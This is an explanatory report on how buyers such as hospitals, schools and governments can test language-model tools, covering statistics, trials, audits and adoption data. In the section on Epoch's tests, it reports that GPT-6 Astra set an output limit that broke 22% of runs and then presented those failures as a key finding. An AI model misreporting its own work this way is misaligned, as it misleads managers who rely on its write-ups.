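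Next, the hospital draws 600 discharges at random from the past three months, covering every ward and every day of the week. The vendor has no part in choosing them and has never seen them. Staff remove the doctor's discharge letter from each file so that the tool can't copy it.

Those original letters then serve as the baseline. Suppose 30 of the 600 (5%) contain a serious error. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, uses a similar comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that people judge each piece of AI work against a paid professional's, and that the headline score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

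Reviewers should grade the tool's letters and the doctors' letters in the same format and in random order, without knowing who or what wrote each one. They should also check each item against the patient's record, because general impressions are unreliable. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model outputs on six scales. Outputs that raters found plausible often gave little sign of their sources or reasoning. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between raters and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.04 for how uncertain an output seemed to 0.23 for how easy it would be to act on. These figures are rough because different people rated different outputs. The scales also measured impressions, whereas two pharmacists who both check whether the warfarin dose matches the chart should agree far more often.

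Suppose 24 of the tool's 600 drafts (4%) contain a serious error. The letters patients receive may have a different error rate, because doctors will edit the drafts. The hospital therefore asks 40 doctors to write 30 letters each from old records, half with the tool and half without, in random order. If the doctors catch half the draft errors and add none of their own, 2% of the letters written with the tool will contain a serious error. The exercise also measures how much time the tool saves.

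Old records are tidier than live ones, because on the wards a blood result may arrive after the tool has written its draft, or the pharmacy's drug list may be a day late. So for the next month the tool runs silently. It drafts a letter for every discharge, but the ward doctors can't see the drafts and write their own letters as usual. Silent running raises an ethical problem, as it did in Nairobi, where nobody saw the alerts about a patient who later died. A reviewer should therefore read the drafts each day and warn the ward if one shows a danger that the doctor's letter leaves out.

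If the results are good, half of the wards start using the tool while the others carry on as before. Staff audit a random sample of letters every month, because they can't calculate an error rate from complaints. Similarly, drug regulators' guidance advises companies not to use voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The hospital also decides in advance what error rate would make it switch the tool off, and it repeats the test on stored cases whenever the vendor changes the model.

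### How many letters are enough

The 3/n rule comes from a short calculation. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance that n randomly chosen letters contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

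| Letters with no serious error | The true rate could still be as high as | Time for the hospital to discharge that many patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 3 days |
| 600 | 0.5% | 18 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 months |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | 25 years |

Drug researchers have used this "rule of three" since at least 1975 for side effects that never appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, after checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters for letters too, because if reviewers notice only a share s of the serious errors, the limit rises to 3/(s × n). If reviewers who catch 80% of serious errors find none in 100 letters, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 3.75%.

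The limit applies only to the kinds of patients in the sample. If 30 of the 600 letters are about children and none of those 30 contains an error, the error rate for children could still be as high as about 10%. A single error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Comparing two error rates usually takes more cases than ruling out a high one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

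n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The hospital needs about 585 letters in each group to show that doctors with the tool make serious errors in 2% of letters rather than 5%, so its 600 are enough. It would need about 6,700 in each group to show that unedited drafts, with errors in 4%, are better than the doctors' own letters, with errors in 5%. The hospital can therefore find out whether the tool helps its doctors a lot, but not whether the unedited drafts are slightly better than the doctors' own letters.

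No affordable test can rule out very rare errors. If the hospital mainly fears a fatal dose that appears once in 50,000 letters, it would do better to have ordinary software copy every dose from the prescribing system, so that the language model never writes one.

### People with a chatbot and the chatbot alone

Buyers are more likely to skip testing staff together with the tool than any other step, but the results can differ greatly from those of the tool alone. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes an experiment that Bean and colleagues published in 2026. They gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants could use one of three language models, and a control group could not. On their own, the models did well on the scenarios. But participants who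 used them chose the right kind of care no more often than the control group, and were worse at identifying relevant conditions.

Bean and colleagues found that users and models exchanged incomplete information and that users had trouble using the models' suggestions. Losses at each stage compound. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it has all the facts, users supply all the facts 70% of the time, and they recognise and follow correct advice 70% of the time. Users would then reach the right answer through the model's advice in only 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 47% of cases. A developer who tested the model on complete case descriptions would report 95%.

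The participants were lay people making simulated decisions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a hospital. A discharge tool reads the patient's record and doesn't depend on the patient to mention the right symptom. But a doctor still has to recognise which parts of a draft to trust. The 2024 trial of diagnosis with GPT-4 found a similar gap among doctors, who gained little from using a model that scored far higher on its own.

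Tests of people and tool together have a better record of predicting performance at work. In Nairobi, treatment notes improved in both the first and second studies of AI Consult, although the effect on patients' health remained uncertain.

### Two leading models at Epoch

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with performance on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

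Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, each meeting 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, which a manager who read only the write-up might have believed.

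A month later, Hong (2026) reported on the companies' next models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models roughly tied on Epoch's capabilities index, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in that round met the standard for employees.

A gap of 17 points is large, but it comes from few tasks. When 11 tasks count equally, one task going from complete failure to complete success raises the average by about nine points. If the November round was about as big, two tasks could account for the whole gap. The result is stronger evidence that models tied on an index can perform differently at work than that Fable 5.2 performs better at work in general.

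Other tests support this reading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it bad at software engineering. Even an accurate index can hide such differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee split Epoch's index by subject for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, three points below Fable 5.1.

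Benchmarks still help a buyer draw up a shortlist. They distinguish models of very different ability, such as those released two years apart, much better than they distinguish the two leaders. In Epoch's October round, models with freely downloadable weights struggled even on well-defined tasks. To choose between the best models for a particular job, a buyer needs to test them on examples of that job.

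Epoch's staff dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. As a direct result of the test, they now partly automate that step in their daily work.

### AI tutors in four settings

Schools and universities have run more randomised trials of AI tools than most professions, and their results show how much the setting matters. Effects are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread.

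*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, where students couldn't use AI. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes trials that teachers ran of Medly, a tutor for the GCSE science exams that English pupils take at about 16. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) examines Khanmigo, a tutor that gives hints inside the practice website Khan Academy, in remedial maths sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools.

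| Tutor and setting | Comparison | Effect on test scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools designed by instructors, 19 universities | Classes without them | +0.32 SD |
| Medly, GCSE science | Usual revision | +0.33 SD |
| Gemini, maths lessons in Sierra Leone | Classes without it | +0.26 SD |
| Khanmigo, remedial maths in Tennessee | Usual sessions, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |

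These effects aren't strictly comparable because the exams and comparison groups differed. But a Tennessee school that relied on the Sierra Leone result would have expected three or four times the gain that Khanmigo students got.

One likely reason is how much students used the tutors. In Sierra Leone, Google asked teachers to build Gemini into half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. In Tennessee, students could open Khanmigo with one click, but the median student messaged it on a third of practice days and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the tutor itself may have added little.

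An AI tutor can even make results worse. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. A version that only gave tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. An evaluator who counted only solved practice problems would have judged the unrestricted version a success.

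Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found a milder case of the same problem. Requiring students to master an exercise made them more likely to get three answers right in a row, but didn't by itself improve their scores on a later test. Combining that requirement with AI help produced the most encouraging later scores, though the gains were only marginally significant. For a discharge tool, the equivalent mistake would be to count how many letters doctors finish each hour without checking what family doctors prescribe afterwards.

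The Sierra Leone trial also shows why the number of people in a trial can mislead. Its 1,763 students sat in 48 classes, and students who share a teacher tend to improve or fall behind together. With m students per class and a correlation ρ between classmates' results, a trial has as much information as one with independent students whose number is smaller by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 37 students in a class and a correlation of 0.2, chosen for illustration, the factor is 8.2. The trial would then provide about as much information as 215 independent students would. A hospital that introduces a tool ward by ward faces the same problem and should use many wards if it can.

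### Matching the evidence to the claim

These mismatches are problems of validity, the extent to which a test score supports the conclusion drawn from it. The law firm Reed Smith describes a framework from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence that applies this idea to AI products. The institute observes that developers often test a model on narrow objectives and then make broad claims about it. Under the framework, an evaluator starts with the claim about a particular use and gathers evidence relevant to that claim.

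Designers of school and psychological tests have long distinguished several kinds of validity, and each raises a practical question about the discharge tool.

| Kind of validity | Question for the hospital |
| --- | --- |
| Content | Do the test letters cover long stays, children and patients on many drugs? |
| Construct | Do the marks reflect accuracy, or do they partly reward good prose? |
| Criterion | Do wards with better letters have fewer prescribing errors after discharge? |
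| External | Will the result hold next winter, or in another hospital? |
| Consequential | Will doctors check the drafts less carefully once they hear that the tool passed? |

A framework of this kind helps a buyer see which claim a vendor's evidence supports. A score on a medical licensing exam, for example, is almost no help in answering the framework's last three questions, and the framework can't supply the missing data.

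### Models that change before the study ends

People who favour quick adoption object that a careful study describes a product that no longer exists. The Tennessee trial ran for two school years, and in January 2026, partway through the second, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open by default. After the trial ended, it began a larger redesign because students weren't seeking help on their own. A school that buys Khanmigo now on the basis of the results would get a somewhat different product from the one tested.

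Some researchers have responded by making trials faster or continuous. *StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutoring with human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The researchers randomly assign students among AI tutors and add new models as they become available. So far, AI and human tutoring have produced equivalent gains. The Medly trials were also designed for speed, but 31% of their students dropped out between the first and last tests, more from the control group than from the tutored group. The trials understated Medly's benefit if the students who left the control group were mostly weaker, or overstated it if they were mostly stronger.

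After each update, a hospital can run the new version overnight on its 600 stored records and have reviewers grade the drafts, instead of repeating every step. By the formula for comparing two rates, about 550 letters per version would usually be enough to detect a rise in serious errors from 4% to 8%. A smaller rise could go unnoticed, which is one reason to keep auditing live letters. Doctors' habits probably change more slowly than models do, so the hospital could repeat the test with doctors perhaps once a year, or sooner if the new drafts look very different.

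### Leaked questions and restricted access

A model that has seen the test questions in training can score well without being able to do the task. This risk is greatest with public benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models for particular tests. A hospital can test a model on new cases, since it produces 1,000 a month that no model has seen. It should still withhold some of its stored cases from the vendor, which could retain whatever the hospital sends.

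A vendor's data retention terms have already prevented an outside evaluation. When Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5, it required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions under those terms.

Testers who did go ahead had trouble telling which model they were testing. Anthropic screened prompts for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In its own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts, and one app showed the switch only in a separate log. Through the interface for programmers, Fable 5 refused those prompts, but testers could choose to retry them on Opus 4.8. Vals AI published scores with and without these retries. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored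 93.18% and ranked second with the retries, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

Both scores are correct, but a buyer needs the one that matches its own setup. A medical product might send such a model many prompts about biology, so its users could get weaker answers or none. Anthropic could also adjust the screening at any time, which would change the product's behaviour without a new model. A hospital should therefore ask for a contract that names the model version, requires notice of any change to the model or its filters, and provides logs of which model wrote each draft. The contract should also let the hospital run its own tests, including automated ones, and publish the results.

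Evaluators can also depend on vendors for money or data. Google tested its own product in Sierra Leone. It registered the plan in advance, which limits its freedom to pick a flattering result afterwards, but according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the data are not available to the public or on request. Oreopoulos and Low worked independently, with money from a foundation, two Canadian research councils and a research network. But they still needed Khan Academy's data on how students used the tutor and its help in arranging the partnership with the schools, both of which a company that expected a bad result could have refused.

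Even when results are public, a vendor can choose which one to stress. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan wrote that he wanted to "anchor on" 0.14 SD, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. The gain across everyone the researchers assigned to the programme was 0.06 to 0.08 SD. Khan explained where his figure came from, and it is relevant to a student who takes part all year. A school district estimating what it would gain from the programme should use the lower figure, because its students will also take part unevenly.

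### Testing on a small budget

A rural hospital or a two-person law firm can't run this whole procedure. If two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on each of 600 letters, grading takes 400 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $40,000, not including any tests of doctors using the tool. If twenty hospitals shared the work, each would pay $2,000.

Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and Singapore's assurance programme already do some shared testing, but small buyers need published error rates for the product they plan to use. A group of hospitals could agree on a definition of a serious error, test the tool together and pool the results of their monthly audits.

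Each hospital would still need to run a small test, because records, abbreviations and drug systems may differ between hospitals. Checking 100 letters would take one reviewer about 33 hours. Even if all 100 were clean, the tool's error rate could still be 3%, but the test would probably expose a serious local fault. If the tool misreads the hospital's drug list in one letter out of ten, the chance that 100 random letters include no such error is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

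Reed Smith suggests that buyers ask for relevant benchmark results during a tender and run pilots with several suppliers on real data. A pilot gives better evidence if the buyer introduces the tool in stages and chooses at random who gets it first. In Tennessee, the researchers assigned one or two of the three grades in each school to the new programme and used the remaining grades for comparison. A small hospital has to introduce new software somewhere first, so choosing the wards by lot adds almost no cost.

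## How organisations adopt, restrict and reject language-model tools

A hospital that can't afford much testing may buy the tool other hospitals use. That is reasonable if those hospitals tested the tool first or would have dropped it if it had failed, but much less so if they were also copying others. How much a buyer can infer from a tool's popularity depends on how organisations choose their tools and why they give them up.

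### How many organisations use the tools

About one in five firms in the United States and the European Union uses AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the American share at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. In the European Union, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. These counts cover every kind of AI, and only 11.8% of the European firms used it to analyse written language.

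Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data from last winter, finds that the 18% of American firms using AI account for 32% of employment. But 57% of those firms used it in three business functions or fewer. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Census Bureau asked only about AI in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it widened the question to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

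Hospitals have moved much faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of 2,203 American hospitals used generative AI in 2025. Scribes were the most common use, at 73%, and 34% of hospitals generated discharge summaries. The share of hospitals using generative AI built into the patient-record system almost doubled to 61%, from 31.5% the year before in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which counted only such tools. Both surveys record a yes or no for each hospital, so a pilot on one ward may count the same as a tool that every doctor has.

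Estimates for individual doctors vary even more. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 British general practitioners (GPs) were using a scribe. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using one in August 2025. Weighting the first survey's answers widened the gap by raising its figure to 43%, so the difference probably comes from timing or from who chooses to answer a survey about AI.

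Derksen and colleagues also asked how GPs had chosen their scribe. Among current users, 63% gave a colleague's recommendation as a reason, 26% said their practice had commissioned it, and 13% named a regional health board. For many of these doctors, no organisation had screened the scribe. Of the 216 who described their use, 20 mentioned help with clinical decisions as well as notes. Law firms may have a similar gap between individual use and official purchases. Nearly all the summer associates in the survey that Hicks cites used AI at work, but that doesn't show how many of their firms had tested or bought the tools.

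### How many of them test

HIT Consultant's *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains* (2025) reports from a government survey that 82% of American hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy in 2024, and 74% for bias. Those figures count a hospital even if it tested only one model out of ten. When Everson and colleagues asked about most or all of a hospital's models, the shares fell to 66% for accuracy, 53% for bias and 53% for monitoring after deployment. A third of the hospitals did none of the three for most of their models.

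These hospitals were less likely to have adopted generative AI, but many had. A rough calculation from Everson and colleagues' percentages suggests that about 23% of the hospitals using both predictive and generative AI in 2024 did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models. Among hospitals that did all three, 40% already used generative AI and another 40% planned to within a year. That would fit careful hospitals taking longer to decide, though they weren't avoiding generative AI.

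All of this concerns predictive models, which are easier to test than language models. Software can compare a sepsis score with what later happened to the patient, but a qualified person has to read a discharge letter to check it. The share of hospitals that properly test their language tools is therefore probably lower.

### Ontario's approved list

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of 20 approved AI scribes so that doctors would not have to screen products themselves. In May 2026 the province's auditor general reported on tests in which each product wrote up two simulated consultations. All 20 had some problem with accuracy or completeness, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. Nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly, and 17 missed key details.

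Two conversations can't establish any one product's error rate, but mistakes must have been common on these conversations for all 20 products to make at least one. If each product made a mistake in 20% of notes, its chance of at least one mistake in two notes would be 36%, and it would be very unlikely for all 20 to make one. The counts don't show how many mistakes a busy doctor's own notes would have contained, and no one had reported harm to a patient.

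The products passed the evaluation because accuracy hardly affected their scores. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that the accuracy of their notes made up 4% of the total score, and a presence in Ontario up to 30%. In principle, a scribe could score 96 out of 100 with entirely inaccurate notes, and a company with no presence in the province could lose 30 points however accurate its product was.

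Published accounts disagree about when the tests took place. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) says they came before the province recommended the scribes in 2024. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) says they came later and that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. If the first account is right, Ontario approved the products despite having evidence of the errors.

The paperwork requirements were also a weak check, since 11 of the 20 vendors never submitted the outside security reports or certificates that the process called for. *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* (2026), written by doctors for Healthy Debate, argues that the agency's reliance on unverified vendor information was a more important finding than the hallucinations. The auditor recommended giving accuracy, bias and security more weight and setting a minimum pass mark for each,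 according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Supply Ontario agreed to yearly external audits but defended its existing weights. The pass mark matters more than the weights, because without a minimum score for accuracy, a vendor can make up for wrong drug names with points in other categories.

### What government trials of Copilot measured

Governments have published more of their own evaluations than most businesses have, and many of these are of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. The largest, the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, gave licences to 20,000 officials. They reported saving 26 minutes a day, but the study had no comparison group.

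The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey responses from 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without a licence. After adjusting for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The department acknowledges that managers and colleagues had nominated many of the users, that nobody had measured their work beforehand, and that every outcome was self-reported. The Australian government's trial also relied on self-reports. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, 86% of participants wanted to keep Copilot, although only one in three used it daily.

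The smallest of these British trials is the most useful, because its evaluators also watched people work. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences issued from October to December 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Of the 300 people who returned usable diaries, 72% were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Volunteers were about twice as likely as the randomly chosen staff to return a diary, though the two groups were similarly satisfied. Microsoft's records show an average of little more than one Copilot action per person per working day.

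The evaluators then gave short tasks to six people with Copilot and five without. An analyst who didn't know which people had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4.0 | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |
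| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |

With 11 people spread over four tasks, one skilled or clumsy participant could have produced any of these differences. Still, the data-analysis row conflicts with users' diary estimates. Users estimated that Copilot saved them two hours per data-analysis task, or 0.6 hours after the evaluators adjusted for unused output and work that nobody would otherwise have done. But the people the evaluators watched were slower at data analysis with Copilot and made more mistakes.

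In the diaries, 22% of respondents said they had seen false or misleading information presented as fact, and 43% said they hadn't. Readers miss many fluent errors, so the 43% figure is poor evidence that the tool's output was correct for those respondents. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this.

### Time saved and time that people think they saved

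METR (2026), the group behind the time-horizon measurements, has tested whether users can judge their own speed. In early 2025, it had experienced programmers (16, according to Fortune) list tasks on software projects they already worked on, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, but the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, a figure that Dubach (2026) repeats in a review of research on coding tools.

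This finding that AI slows programmers down is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

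An experiment can miss most of the time AI saves if developers don't submit the tasks where it helps most. Suppose all tasks are equally long, and AI saves 50% of the time on 40% of them and 4% on the rest. The overall saving is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 4% = 22.4%, but if developers submit only the second kind of task, the experiment will measure a saving of 4%.

The first study is still good evidence that satisfied users can be wrong even about whether a tool saves time, so surveys like those in the Copilot trials can't settle that question. The second shows why a hospital that wants a comparison group should set one up before its doctors get used to the tool. Later, they may not agree to work without it.

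### What hospitals found in their own tests

The University of California, San Diego, tested a tool from Epic, its medical-records supplier, before putting it into use. The tool summarises a patient's earlier notes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten doctors tried it on recent patients' records in August and September 2024. Epic required a simple rating of each summary, and the hospital also encouraged free-text comments. Comments on 147 summaries included 46 about missing information and five about hallucinations or other errors. In one of those five, the tool described a severe narrowing of a heart valve as moderate.

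Some summaries with positive ratings also drew critical comments, so the vendor's form alone would have missed part of the problem. The doctors still judged the tool acceptable as a starting point, but not as a replacement for reading the notes. Omissions are harder to notice than inventions, so even 46 may be too few.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared AI summaries with those written by doctors at a Dutch teaching hospital. Clinicians scored 292 pairs without knowing which summary was AI-generated. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both, so a buyer who looked only at that score would have seen no difference. But both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%, and they rejected nine of the AI summaries outright.

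The Cleveland Clinic compared five AI scribes over six months before choosing one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Cleveland Clinic rolls out Ambience's AI for doctors after testing scribe technologies* (2025). Shorter trials may be less effective at screening out unsuitable tools. One clinician quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* said they did not have enough time "to fully assess the tools before decisions were made".

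Some hospitals have also withdrawn tools. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual assistant that advised patients where to seek care. In 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when more suitable care was available, and fewer than 100 patients a month used it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*. The hospital noticed the fault after the tool had already given patients bad advice. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, replaced a commercial documentation tool with its own because of data security concerns.

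### Why people stop using a tool

Popularity would be a better guide to accuracy if inaccurate products lost their users. Derksen and colleagues asked 136 GPs why they had stopped using an AI scribe, and allowed more than one answer.

| Reason for stopping | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The practice did not support it | 32% |
| Legal risk and liability | 28% |
| The scribe was no longer available | 18% |
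| Concerns about using AI scribes | 15% |
| High cost | 15% |
| Little perceived benefit | 10% |
| An official request to stop | 9% |

The table has no separate row for inaccuracy, though the concerns about liability and about scribes in general may include it. Two thirds of these GPs meant to use a scribe again, so most had apparently not concluded that the product was bad.

Users also keep tools they know make mistakes. Of the 141 current users in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant to critical implications. Yet 80% said the AI scribe reduced the time they spent on documentation, and 55% thought its notes were better than standard ones. They may be right to keep it if they catch the errors and their old notes were worse. But their continued use is weak evidence that the scribe is accurate, because they may be accepting errors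 that mostly affect patients in return for saving their own time.

Staff sometimes ignore a tool that the organisation has already paid for. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that clinicians in real pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and edited nearly all the ones they did use. The financial return can also be small. A study of AI scribes at several American hospitals found that seeing more patients brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician, according to Mass General Brigham. If the tool costs more than that, a hospital needs another reason to buy it, such as making doctors less exhausted.

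### The claim that 95% of AI projects fail

The most widely quoted figure on failure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which says that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI. Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released the report in summer 2025. Sanders describes its evidence as 52 interviews, about 150 survey responses collected at four conferences, and a review of 300 publicly announced projects.

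The 95% seems to come from a chart about AI tools built for a specific task, in which 60% of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. So 5 of every 20 organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, a failure rate of 75%. The 95% would also include the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. According to the same report, nearly 40% of organisations had deployed general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, which is unclear, 5% would be about three organisations.

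To count as a success, a pilot also had to have a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. BigDATAwire points out that pilots with smaller benefits counted as failures. It also reports NANDA's finding that tools built with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house 33%. Those rates are hard to reconcile with a 5% success rate unless the report measured something different each time. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, called on the project to release its data or retract the report, according to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025). NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had some interest in concluding that existing tools fall short.

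Even a sound failure rate for pilots would be hard to interpret. A hospital that tries four AI scribes and keeps the best one has acted sensibly, yet three of its four pilots would count as failures.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had bought for about A$440,000 from Deloitte, one of the world's largest consulting firms. The report reviewed the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte had both the staff and the incentive to check its work, but Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that don't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

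In October the department published a corrected report, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a version of GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

That may be true, but the references were there so that a reader could check the recommendations. Deloitte's reviewers passed the report and the department accepted it without checking them, and someone outside both organisations found the errors. The case also shows a limit to what a buyer can achieve by testing its own software. The department hadn't chosen GPT-4o, and at first its readers had no way of knowing that a language model had helped to write the report. An organisation in that position can require its suppliers to disclose their use of AI and look up a random sample of the references before it pays.

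### Bans and rules on buying

Some organisations reject the technology altogether. The two largest American school districts announced bans in September 2026, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's applies to elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Both cover student use of generative AI in general, so they exclude a tutor that raised scores in a trial as well as a chatbot that writes homework, and they don't show how well any particular product works. A district can still have good reasons for a general ban. Schools don't have the staff to test every product, and high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse in later exams.

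Unenforced restrictions may have little effect. In June 2025 NHS England asked GPs to stop using scribes that didn't meet its data and safety standards, and reminded them that they or their practices were liable. Only 12 of the 136 former users in the survey by Derksen and colleagues gave an official request as a reason for stopping.

A few rules now make testing a condition of use. The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An assistant that only drafts emails would usually not qualify. Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it doesn't meet the requirements. They had until April 2026 to comply. An agency that can't inspect the model can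 test it by sending it queries and studying the answers. Agencies can grant waivers, and the memorandum exempts some small pilots. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers contracts for buying AI.

A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers language models specifically and tells agencies to buy models that are truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is lacking. But it relies mainly on vendor documents, such as a model description and an acceptable-use policy, and Ontario's experience suggests that documents alone are a poor way to screen products.

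The nearest equivalent for American hospitals is a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of these hospitals, launched it in June 2026, according to HIT Consultant (2026). One of its five areas is monitoring and validating safety. Hospitals that already test their AI tools are the most likely to apply, so the certificate may do more to help patients and partners identify careful hospitals than to change how the others work.

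### Two kinds of mistake

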